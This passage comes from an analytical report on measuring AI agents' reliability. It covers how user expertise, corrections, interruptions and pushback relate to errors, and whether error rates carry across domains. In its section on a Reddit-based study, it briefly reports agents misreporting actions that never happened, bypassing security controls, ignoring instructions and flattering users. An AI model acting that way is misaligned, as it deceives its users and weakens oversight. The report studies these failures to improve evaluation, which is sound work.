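A session counted as in trouble if the transcript contained strong evidence that something had gone wrong, such as failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. It counted as abandoned if the model judged it a failure and it had produced no code. On most measures, results improve most between novice and intermediate users, and deep expertise adds little more. If the pattern holds outside coding, an accountant who learned the basics of contract law might get most of the benefit that a lawyer does.

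The comparison of troubled sessions may understate the value of expertise. Anthropic notes in a footnote that experts get into trouble less often than novices, and that the work in their troubled sessions is worth about twice as much on average. The researchers controlled for estimated value, but that is a rough guide to difficulty. If experts still got stuck on harder problems than novices did, the difference between 4% and 15% is smaller than it would be on equally hard problems.

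Experts also got more work out of each message. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and 600 words of output. A typical prompt from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. But much of this difference comes from who the users were and what they were working on. With controls for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale added 9% more actions and 13% more output. There are four steps from novice to expert, so the increases compound to

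> actions: 1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41
>
> output: 1.13⁴ ≈ 1.63

or 41% more actions and 63% more output, compared with 140% and over 400% in the raw figures. Even the smaller difference would affect a count of interventions, since someone who counted messages per action would record fewer of them for an expert using the same agent. Long runs are not proof of expertise, though. Claude took the most actions per prompt, about 16, in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions itself.

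Whether the user worked in software made much less difference. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. They reached at least partial success 89% and 88% of the time, respectively. The lawyers and managers who choose to use a coding agent are probably not typical of their professions, so the gap might be wider if everyone had to use one. Still, understanding the problem seems to matter more than being able to write the code.

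### Is the result circular?

The same model rated both the users' expertise and the outcomes from the same transcripts, so some of the relationship between the two could come from how Anthropic measured them.

Requests for checks are the clearest example. Asking Claude to run the right tests raises a user's expertise rating, and passing tests are one of the signs that turn a success into a verified one. Suppose that novices and experts both succeed in 60% of sessions, but that hard evidence of success appears in a quarter of the novices' successful sessions and half of the experts'. These numbers are invented, but they produce a gap like the one in the study:

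> novices: 60% × 25% = 15% verified success
>
> experts: 60% × 50% = 30% verified success

If a user asks for something impossible and Claude explains why, the explanation lowers the user's expertise rating, and the session is also likely to fail. The low rating may be fair, but a rating based on the whole session partly reflects how the session went, and the aim was to measure what the user knew at the start. Rating only the opening message would avoid this problem. When a user corrects Claude, the user looks more expert but also supplies evidence that the output was wrong, which should narrow the gap in success between users rated high and low.

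The user's confirmation can distort the results in either direction. Managers had the highest rate of verified success of any large occupational group, and Anthropic suggests that they may be more likely to tell Claude when they get what they asked for. Experts may do the same because they can recognise a good result. But a novice who doesn't notice an error may thank the agent for faulty work, which makes the session look like a success. If novices miss as many errors as the experiments on detection suggest, their true success rate could be well below the recorded one.

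The difference in outright failure is a much more reliable guide to how far knowledge improves the work than the doubling of verified success. About 23% of novices' sessions fell short of even partial success, compared with 8% or 9% for intermediate users and above, and this judgement did not require tests or confirmation. Abandonment also depends partly on whether the session produced any code, which Claude Code records automatically. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that sessions go badly more often when the user seems not to understand the task, and that competent users do nearly as well as experts.

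Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, calls the findings preliminary. Its researchers could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards, and they excluded automated use, a substantial share of activity. They checked the model's ratings against automatic records and a stronger model, which agreed on the majority of sessions. They also say many sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

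### One task, one agent, 20 people

Ma and colleagues avoided much of this circularity by surveying people about their expertise before the task and scoring their work afterwards. They recruited 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, and gave them all the same assignment and the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. A large American software company had used the assignment to test applicants for data science jobs.

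Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The assignment made clear that the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute and explain what it could legitimately show. When the researchers gave the agent only the assignment, it built the substitute from the same information it then used to make predictions. For example, if the agent labels everyone who works long hours as a leaver and then uses hours to predict who will leave, the model will be very accurate but will have learned nothing about who leaves. In the researchers' tests, the reported accuracy was about 90% or higher.

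Of the 20 participants, 15 produced a trained model, and 11 of those models had this fault. Experts more often broke the problem into parts, questioned assumptions and steered the agent, while novices more often handed over important decisions and struggled to judge the results. People who delegated more completed more of the assignment, but their solutions were more likely to be invalid. An evaluator who counted only finished parts could easily conclude that the agent worked best for novices.

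Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. Stated willingness to delegate was also only weakly related to how involved participants stayed. Records of what people did are therefore a better guide to how they steer the agent than a questionnaire.

Ma and colleagues studied 20 people on one task, so they present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. The time limit may also have put the experts at a disadvantage. The company had given job applicants several days for the task, without AI, and careful participants might have finished more of the work with more time.

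The researchers added two exercises without AI, in which participants improved a plan and evaluated a finished analysis. Everyone started from the same material, so these exercises measure skill at spotting and fixing problems separately from the agent's help. A comparison of two domains could include a similar exercise in each.

### The "GenAI wall"

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at IG, a British financial technology company, that varied workers' distance from the task and their access to AI. It compared three groups of employees. The insiders regularly wrote articles for the company's website. The "adjacent outsiders" were marketing specialists who knew what such articles were for but had not written any. The "distant outsiders" were data scientists and software developers with no background in marketing or writing.

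Each of the 78 participants first planned an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly chose who could use IG's own generative AI tools. Company executives scored the results from 1 to 5, and Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports these averages:

| Group | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
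|---|---|---|---|
| Web writers | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

AI almost eliminated the differences in planning. The technology specialists were 0.80 points behind the writers without AI and 0.07 behind with it. In writing, they were still 0.58 points behind when both groups had AI, and they scored no better with it (3.38) than without it (3.42). The marketing specialists came within 0.04 points of the writers, so a working knowledge of the field seems to have been enough, as in Anthropic's data.

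Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’*, use interviews conducted after the experiment to explain the difference. Bojinov co-authored the paper. Most people can tell whether an outline covers a topic, but improving an article requires many small judgements about tone and audience. The technology specialists treated the articles like technical documentation. They removed promotional language they did not recognise as useful, cut articles below the best length for search engines, and deleted the lines inviting readers to act. One data scientist admitted adding "random stuff" to make the text sound more like marketing.

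If this explanation is right, an evaluator's corrections can make the agent's work worse, and counting the corrections would not show this. But Bojinov told Charter that people working in areas they don't understand are "just performing at the baseline of the model". Harvard Business Review also reports that many technology specialists copied and pasted the AI's suggestions. Scores for the unedited AI drafts would help show whether the outsiders made the drafts worse or only failed to improve them, but none of these accounts gives any.

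Splitting participants into three groups and two conditions leaves about 13 people per average, so the small differences in the table mean little. The researchers could randomise access to AI but not occupation, and developers may differ from marketers in their interest in writing as well as their knowledge of it. The tools also date from 2025 or earlier, and Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as AI improves. Even so, the contrast between planning and writing is relevant to choosing tasks, since an accountant's lack of legal knowledge may matter little for outlining a contract but a great deal for writing the finished version.

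### When experts work on their own projects

Expertise does not guarantee that AI will save time. In METR's early-2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, experienced developers worked on software projects they already knew well. According to *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026), 16 developers carried out 246 tasks, and the trial randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% range from 2% to 39% longer. Ma and colleagues note that the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

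This result is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a slowdown, but METR believes the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

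Some developers refused to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial was therefore missing many tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to report their time.

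Neither trial can show how much the developers' expertise helped, because neither had novices do the same tasks. Both also measured time, not errors. But the second trial shows how task selection could distort a comparison between domains. An accountant who knows what an agent does well in bookkeeping might choose bookkeeping tasks that suit it, but give it whatever contracts come up. Drawing the tasks at random prevents this.

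### Separating the agent from the person using it

If the evaluator also writes the instructions and steers the agent, comparing results inside and outside the evaluator's field measures how well that person and the agent work together. An accountant who plans to use the agent for contracts may need to know this. But the comparison is misleading for a law firm deciding whether to buy the agent, because its lawyers would write better instructions and catch more problems as the agent works.

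Running the same tasks with fixed instructions separates the two. A specialist in each domain writes complete instructions, and the agent works from them without further help. The accountant then gives the agent the same tasks in the usual way, with follow-up messages. A third run, using only the accountant's opening instructions, can give a finer breakdown. Specialists check all the finished work without knowing which run produced it, so the accountant's ability to spot errors does not affect the result. The figures below are invented and show errors per 100 tasks.

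| How the agent received the task | Bookkeeping | Contracts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's instructions, no steering | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| Accountant's instructions, no steering | 20 | 34 | 14 |
| Accountant's instructions and steering | 12 | 32 | 20 |

In the accountant's hands, the agent makes 20 more errors per 100 tasks in contracts than in bookkeeping. Only four of these remain when specialists write the instructions. The accountant's weaker instructions for contracts add ten more. Steering accounts for the last six, because it prevents eight errors in bookkeeping but only two in contracts. As a sum for each domain,

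> errors in finished work = errors with specialist's instructions + errors added by the user's instructions − errors prevented by steering
>
> bookkeeping: 20 + 0 − 8 = 12
>
> contracts: 24 + 10 − 2 = 32

At detection rates of 80% and 30%, the accountant would find about ten errors in each batch and would probably conclude, wrongly, that the agent was equally reliable in both domains.

Those detection rates may even be too high for steered work if the errors were planted in unsteered work. Steering removes the errors that the accountant notices while the agent is working, so the ones left at the end are more likely to be errors they can't recognise. The planted errors should therefore go into work that the accountant has already steered.

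Ma and colleagues' study includes a simple version of this comparison. The agent's unguided solution had the circular fault, as did 11 of the 15 models that people built with its help. The other four models suggest that some people steered the agent away from it. A single unguided run is not enough to establish this, so the evaluator should repeat some tasks in every row of the table.

When the instructions are fixed and nobody answers the agent's questions, an agent that sensibly checks an ambiguous requirement will do worse than one that guesses. To avoid this, the specialist can prepare a sheet of facts in advance, and whoever runs the test can answer only from that sheet. They should not volunteer anything the agent did not ask about, because that would steer it.

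The full table requires specialists to check 600 pieces of work, before any repeats. Someone who doesn't need to know whether instructions or steering made the difference can leave out the middle row and reduce the checking by a third. If that is still too much, they can use a single row, chosen according to who will use the agent. A firm choosing an agent for its specialists can use the top row, and should let some of them steer if that is how they will work. An accountant deciding whether to use the agent for contracts needs only the bottom row.

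## What records of deployed agents show about errors and corrections

Companies that use agents can rarely run the same tasks several ways and have specialists check every version. But they do have records, such as how often users object, how often someone stops the agent, and how much of its work people keep. These records cover far more work than the experiments do, and they come from people who needed the results. However, they indicate reliability only if people make more corrections when agents make more errors, and the evidence for that is weak.

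### Pushback in coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents on public software projects. The September 2026 version contains more than 229,000 user prompts from over 700 projects. All the users had installed the company Entire's tool, which saves each conversation alongside the finished code and records which lines the agent wrote.

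In sessions with Claude Code, which make up 69% of the dataset, users pushed back against the agent's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in 4.5%, or about half of all turns together. This does not mean that the agent went wrong half the time. An AI model sorted the prompts into four categories, and only some of them describe errors:

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The user supplies missing information, points out a mistake or changes the requirements | "you changed the wrong file" |
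| Rejection | The user refuses or reverses the work without explaining what was wrong | "undo that" |
| Failure report | The user reports that something does not work | "the tests are failing" |
| No pushback | The user asks a question or moves on to the next step | "now add a login page" |

The first category includes both the agent's errors and the user's changes of mind. If a user switches to another approach, that counts as a correction even if the agent did exactly what they first asked.

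The model that sorted the prompts also made mistakes. On 100 prompts labelled by two researchers, its labels for whether the user was pushing back matched theirs 79% of the time. The researchers, working separately, had agreed with each other 94% of the time. If the model was right about 79% of all prompts, its mistakes may largely cancel out. But the true rate of pushback could be as low as 25% if every mistake was a false report of pushback, or as high as 67% if every mistake was a failure to detect it.

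The sample is unusual too. People who install a new tool and publish their conversations are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. The tool also saves a session only when it leads to saved code, so the dataset probably lacks many sessions in which the user gave up on the agent's work. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. An AI model rated the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 for success on average. If a further 20% of all sessions were missing and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be

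> 73.2 × (1 − 0.20) = 58.6

Someone who gives up on an agent's work and does the job by hand may never correct the agent, so a log of corrections can leave out the worst failures.

### When the agent writes nearly everything

In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user saved to the project, which is known as vibe coding. In another 34%, the user and the agent both contributed. Users pushed back at about the same rate whichever way they worked, and they kept more of the agent's code when vibe coding (65.0%) than when writing code jointly with it (55.9%). On both measures, the agent seems at least as reliable when it writes nearly all the code as when the user writes some of it.

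Vibe coding produced less secure code, however. Baumann and colleagues scanned each project before and after every change with Semgrep, a program that searches code for known kinds of security weakness. Vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for jointly written changes and 0.12 for changes people wrote themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that users may have kept more vibe-coded work because it was better or because they looked at it less closely. The security results make the second explanation more plausible but do not rule out the first.

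The comparison has several weaknesses. Pushback is measured per prompt, but vulnerabilities are measured per line. Users typed more for each line they saved when vibe coding, so they may have pushed back more often per line. Semgrep also flags risky patterns that attackers can't always exploit, and two of its rules produced 46% of the new findings.

The rate of 0.12 for people's own code may not mean that people write safer code. The rate for all code was 0.13. If the three kinds of change make up that total, vibe-coded changes supplied less than 6% of the added lines, even though they came from a much larger share of sessions, so some of the other changes must have been very large. If these were bulk additions, such as copied libraries, they would have lowered the rate per line.

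Across all sessions with agent-written code, 59.4% of the lines the agent produced reached the finished work. Users deleted about 30%, and the agent overwrote most of the other lines that did not survive. In a manual check of 100 deletions, 92 did not reappear in any form, so users had mostly discarded the code rather than moved it. But programmers also discard code when an experiment ends or their plans change, and they keep faulty code when they do not notice the fault. The roughly 40% that disappeared therefore measures waste, which may be higher or lower than the error rate.

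Pushback also varied with the kind of work, reaching 74% for work on the visual parts of a program. Users may correct this work more often because they can see the result on the screen, but agents may also be worse at visual design, or users may be fussier about it.

### Failures that users do not mention

A user who does not object may be satisfied or may not have noticed a problem. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to tell these cases apart in 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose users received free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats.

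An AI model judged that 63% of the conversations contained a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. The user clearly reacted in 12%, and the remaining 9% were mixed. Often the user left. In other common cases, ChatGPT gave a plausible answer to a slightly different question, or a confident wrong answer that the user accepted.

These were chats, not agent sessions, and the 79% depends heavily on how short many of them were. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no later chance to object. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. That figure is probably more useful for agents, whose users usually send several messages. At that rate, a company relying on complaints would still miss half of the failures.

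The chats are also old, dating from April 2023 to May 2024, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To see whether the results still held, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 single-message prompts from the collection. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. The rerun is evidence that failures have become rarer, but no user saw the new answers or could complain about them, so it cannot show whether today's users would notice more of the failures.

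Both sets of results rely on AI annotators. Three models first tagged each message with signals, such as the user expressing frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 then decided from the tags alone whether the conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of these judgements, compared with 86% when each read the conversations directly. The higher figure doesn't show that the judgements were more accurate, because a mistake in the shared tags could lead both models to the same wrong answer.

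Opus was also far more capable than the models in the original chats, which helped it recognise their mistakes. It had no such advantage over the newer models, one of which was Opus itself, so the failure rate may have fallen partly because Opus missed more of their failures.

Among the ten most common subjects, visible failures were most over-represented in software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest this is because code is easy to verify and its users are often experts willing to object. They worry more about subjects with few visible failures, where users may not be spotting mistakes.

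### Whether serious failures are easier to notice

For agents, a count of serious failures may depend more on who is looking, whereas the hospital data on blood clots suggested it would depend less. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) uses 163,487 Reddit posts to list 23 ways in which agents depart from what their users expect, such as ignoring an instruction, reporting an action that never happened or bypassing a security control.

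Seventy-three experienced users of agents then read short scenarios based on the posts. They rated five kinds of failure from 1 to 5 for how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. Participants tended to think the more serious kinds were harder to notice. The rank correlation was −0.61 (p = 0.002), where −1 means that the two rankings are exact opposites. Bypassing a security control received the highest severity rating, at 4.24.

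The difference from hospitals may arise because a large blood clot often makes a patient ill whether or not anyone scans them, while an agent that switches off a security check may deliver work that still runs normally. If so, a comparison that counts only serious errors will still be affected by differences in how well evaluators detect them.

The ratings are opinions about written scenarios, though, not detection rates, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. Familiarity could also explain part of the correlation. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious and 0.5 points easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible, so common failures would tend to look both milder and more noticeable. Mittal and colleagues also left out cases where the agent could not do the task, so their results are about how agents behave more than whether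 the agents' answers are right.

The study also shows that memory is an unreliable record of errors. Before reading any scenarios, participants had to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind Mittal and colleagues were studying, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. How often participants recalled a type of failure had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how many recognised it from a scenario. Someone comparing two domains should therefore log errors as they find them rather than recall them at the end.

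### Who catches errors in a team of agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and correct one another, so not all corrections come from people. For *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept a complete record of one such team at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One scientist worked with the agents for more than 50 hours in total on three X-ray experiments on films of tiny crystals. A lead agent passed work to specialised agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and produced reports and charts.

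Afterwards, an AI model went through the messages and identified 392 corrections. For each one, it looked for who had introduced the error, who caught it first and who fixed it. These are the totals for the three experiments:

| | Introduced | Caught | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 (5%) | 57 (15%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| Lead agent | 190 (48%) | 176 (45%) | 74 (19%) |
| Specialised agents | 145 (37%) | 159 (41%) | 70 (18%) |
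| Not credited to anyone | 36 (9%) | 0 | 247 (63%) |

The last figure in the table is high mainly because 146 of the errors were mistaken statements, such as a wrong diagnosis, that needed no fix beyond being pointed out. In another 89 cases, the message that pointed out the error also reported the fix, and the audit did not credit these fixes to anyone. For the other 12, the audit found no message reporting a fix.

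A log of only the scientist's corrections would have contained 57 errors, about a seventh of those the whole team caught. It would also have shown the fewest errors in the second experiment, where the team caught the most. The scientist caught 17 errors in the first experiment, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, while the whole team caught 87, 162 and 143.

The way the team worked may explain this. In the second experiment, the lead agent could process only a fifth as much text at once, and the software had to condense its record of the conversation 21 times, compared with once or twice in the others. The specialised agents corrected many of the lead agent's statements about their programs, which left fewer of its errors for the scientist to find.

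The scientist also found different kinds of error. The team had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting, but the scientist noticed on a chart that the measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The agent that chose the positions then found and corrected the fault in its program. Luthra and colleagues conclude that the agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense. An evaluator from another field might have caught the grid error, which only required comparing two numbers, but would have been less likely to notice, as the scientist did, that measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure.

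The record contains only errors that somebody caught, so none of these figures is a detection rate. The study also covers only one scientist and one instrument. Two models from another company checked the audit and confirmed 84% and 79% of the correction histories, counting a history as confirmed only if every step was right. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the scientist's share is so small that correcting moderate errors in the audit would still leave it small.

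### Planned checks and chosen interruptions

Many interventions are scheduled in advance. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) collected survey responses from 306 people who build agents and analysed those from the 86 whose systems were already in use or on trial. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agents ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% said fewer than five. In interviews with 20 teams, developers said they deliberately limited their agents to keep them reliable.

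An agent that has to stop every five steps will involve a person about ten times in a 50-step task, even if it makes no errors. Counting the stops therefore measures how the company designed the process. To learn how reliable the agent is, the company needs to record what happens at each stop, especially whether the person approves the work or changes it.

People also do most of the evaluation. Of the 31 respondents who described their methods, 74% relied on human checks and 52% used an AI model as a judge; some used both. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no set of test tasks with known answers. Such teams mostly learn about the errors that their reviewers and users notice. Outside feedback can be slow. If an agent handles insurance approvals, the team may discover a mistake only when a patient's approval is late or money has been lost.

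Some teams had a better arrangement, in which they sent experts the work in which an AI judge had low confidence and had people check a random sample of the work in which it had high confidence.

The survey ran from July to October 2025, mostly reached people in the researchers' own networks, and received few answers to some questions. Agents now often run for much longer without stopping, so the step counts are probably out of date. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how teams approach deployment, not as fixed percentages.

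As users gain experience with an agent, they more often let it act without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users of Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

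New Claude Code users check each action beforehand, so they have less reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when they want to change something. If an accountant approves every step in an unfamiliar domain but lets the agent run in a familiar one, there will be more interruptions in the familiar domain even if the agent is equally good at both. In its study of users' expertise, however, Anthropic rated knowledge of the task, which is not the same as experience with Claude Code. The most experienced users were also unusual, since anyone who reached 750 sessions in the five months the data can cover averaged about five a day.

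Errors were only one reason users interrupted Claude. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to provide missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users had enough help to continue alone in 7%, wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7%, and changed their requirements in 5%. The 32% includes both errors by the agent and cases where the user had left out information.

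Anthropic estimated that, among requests from other companies' software, people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer. A company could therefore record fewer interventions on the tasks where it expects more errors.

### Why corrections might fall over time

Anthropic also reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of times its own staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same period, Claude's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled.

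A fall like this could mean that the agent improved, that people checked its work less carefully, or that they gave it different tasks. The table shows how each could produce the same two averages. The other numbers are invented, and for simplicity every intervention corrects one error.

| | Errors per session | Share caught | Interventions | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 6.75 | 80% | 5.4 | 1.4 |
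| December, if the agent improved | 4.1 | 80% | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| December, if people checked less | 6.75 | 49% | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| December, if the tasks were easier | 4.1 | 80% | 3.3 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the agent is as good as before, with 8.75 errors per hard session and 2.5 per easy one. Only the share of hard sessions has changed, falling from 68% to 26%. If people check less, the errors left in the work more than double while interventions fall.

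The doubled success rate is the best evidence that Claude improved, because less careful checking would not by itself help it finish harder tasks. This evidence is not conclusive, because if Claude judged success from the session records, as in the study of users' expertise, it may have counted some faulty work as successful. In SWE-chat, the share of agent code that reached the finished work also rose, from 44.3% in the April 2026 version to 59.4% in the September version. But the number of projects more than tripled between the two versions, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so part of the change may come from different users and agents.

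An agent can also need fewer corrections because it asks more questions, since a user's answer may prevent a mistake before the agent acts. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

People can get used to approving an agent's actions and catch very few errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the actions they had to approve. Only 13.6% blocked it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used the result to promote an automatic alternative, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index* also reports that, in nearly 10,000 conversations, people were less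 likely to check Claude's accuracy when its work looked polished. If newer models produce more polished work, people may correct it less even where it is wrong.

A change in tasks may explain part of the fall. Anthropic's engineers and researchers said in a company survey that 27% of their work with Claude was tasks they would not otherwise have done. People may check optional work less strictly than work that others depend on. But the survey does not show that this share grew between August and December, so its result can't explain the fall on its own.

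Changes in tasks can also hide an improvement. In SWE-chat, users interrupted and pushed back at a fairly steady rate from January to September 2026, while the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% to over 50%. The agents may have improved while users gave them more to do. Reddit posts about agents fit this explanation. Mittal and colleagues found that between January 2025 and June 2026, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of the failures that users described, while the share involving agents that wasted resources, kept running without progress or stopped too early grew. They suggest that users began delegating larger tasks as agents became better at following instructions. But these are shares of complaints, so one kind can fall just because another has grown.

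A better agent probably explains much of the drop in interventions per session among Anthropic's staff, but we can't tell from the published figures how much. Shorter sessions would also have lowered that number, whereas if sessions became longer and more ambitious, Claude improved by more than 39%.

A company can separate the three explanations by collecting a little more data. It can test whether the agent has improved by giving every new version the same small set of tasks, as long as the same specialists check the results or the reviewers overlap, as with the interviewing agent. It can plant a few errors in each period to test whether people are still checking as carefully, and record the type and estimated length of each task to see whether the work has changed.

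## Judging an agent's work in a domain you do not know

A company may have specialists who can check an agent's work, but an accountant who wants an agent to draft contracts may be able to afford only a few days of a lawyer's time. The cheapest estimate of the agent's error rate on contracts is then the rate the accountant has already measured on bookkeeping. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how much agents' error rates vary between domains.

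### Carrying an error rate across domains

Evaluators have good reason to test an agent in a domain they know. In *Avoid the AI Expertise Trap*, Miessler (2026) writes that an AI system sounds smarter the further a topic is from the listener's expertise. He recommends keeping a set of deep questions from one's own field to try on every new system. An accountant also misses fewer of an agent's errors in bookkeeping than in contracts, so the error count for bookkeeping is more accurate. But Miessler offers no data, and his advice is about where to test, so it leaves open whether the results hold in other domains.

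Tests that cover several domains suggest that an agent's reliability in one domain often does not carry over to another. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested 16 models on 555 business tasks for agents that use tools. On average, the models succeeded at 90% of onboarding tasks but only 56% of customer support tasks. Someone who knew only onboarding would have expected about 10 failures per 100 support tasks, but the models averaged 44. Someone who knew only customer support would have been far too pessimistic about onboarding, the mistake that Crichton's courtroom maxim leads to.

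All 16 models did worse on customer support than on the test overall. Published results for other agents can therefore help an evaluator guess how an agent will do in an unfamiliar domain. If most agents do worse at contracts than at bookkeeping, the accountant's agent probably does too. But the size of the gap varies a lot between agents. Two small models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B, tied at 64.3% overall. GPT-4.1 Nano succeeded at 81% of retail tasks and 32% of customer support tasks, while Nemotron's results varied less between domains.

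The ranking of stronger agents also changes between domains. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that work on websites, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 62.3% overall. Codex scored higher on communication tasks (81.8% to 72.7%), while Claude Code led all the agents in design and business operations. Based on the percentages, there seem to have been only 44 communication tasks, in which case the gap is four tasks and could be chance.

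A good overall result can hide a weakness in the domain where people most expect an agent to be strong. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall across 11 domains, including law, finance and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering. The 206 tasks average about 19 per domain, so the domain results are much less certain than the overall ranking.

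### Fifty-two professions

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) makes a much wider comparison, called DELEGATE-52, of 19 models in 52 professional domains. Grading this work would normally require specialists in every domain. Laban and colleagues avoided this by giving the models pairs of instructions, the second of which should undo the first. In one accounting task, the model splits a real organisation's ledger into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files back into a single ledger in date order, which should match the original.

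For each domain, the researchers wrote a program that compares the two versions by meaning. In a recipe, for example, 0.2 kg of butter counts as the same as 200 g, but 800 g counts as a serious change. Each test chained ten round trips, or 20 edits, to simulate a long delegated task.

By the end, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and the average for all 19 models was 50%. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a domain if its final score was at least 98%. Python programming was the only domain where most models were ready (17 of the 19). The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was ready in only 11 of the 52 domains. A programmer who tested it on Python would have found almost nothing wrong, and would have been mistaken to expect the same in most other fields.

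The models generally did better with code and with repetitive, highly structured documents than with ordinary prose. If that pattern holds for agents in general, the form of the documents may predict an agent's reliability better than how similar two professions are, and an agent should handle a ledger more reliably than a contract.

A few large failures caused about 80% of the damage. The models did near-perfect work on some round trips and lost 10 to 30 points or more on a few others, rather than steadily losing about 1.4% per edit, which would also add up to 25% over 20 edits. After two edits, 14% of GPT-5.4's runs had at least one large failure, and after 20 edits 55% did. A short trial can therefore miss failures that longer work would expose, even in the same domain. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20.

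These figures probably overstate the damage that today's agents would do. The newest models in the study date from March 2026, and OpenAI's score had already risen from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. In the main test, the models rewrote whole files without tools. Four of them scored 6 points lower on average with simple tools. But Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and points out that commercial systems can limit the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools.

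Each domain has its own scoring program, so a small difference between two domains may also come from the scoring. Scoring is unlikely to explain why the loss is so much lower in Python. Microsoft puts the average loss there at under 1%, compared with 19% to 34% for strong models across all domains.

### Freelance work

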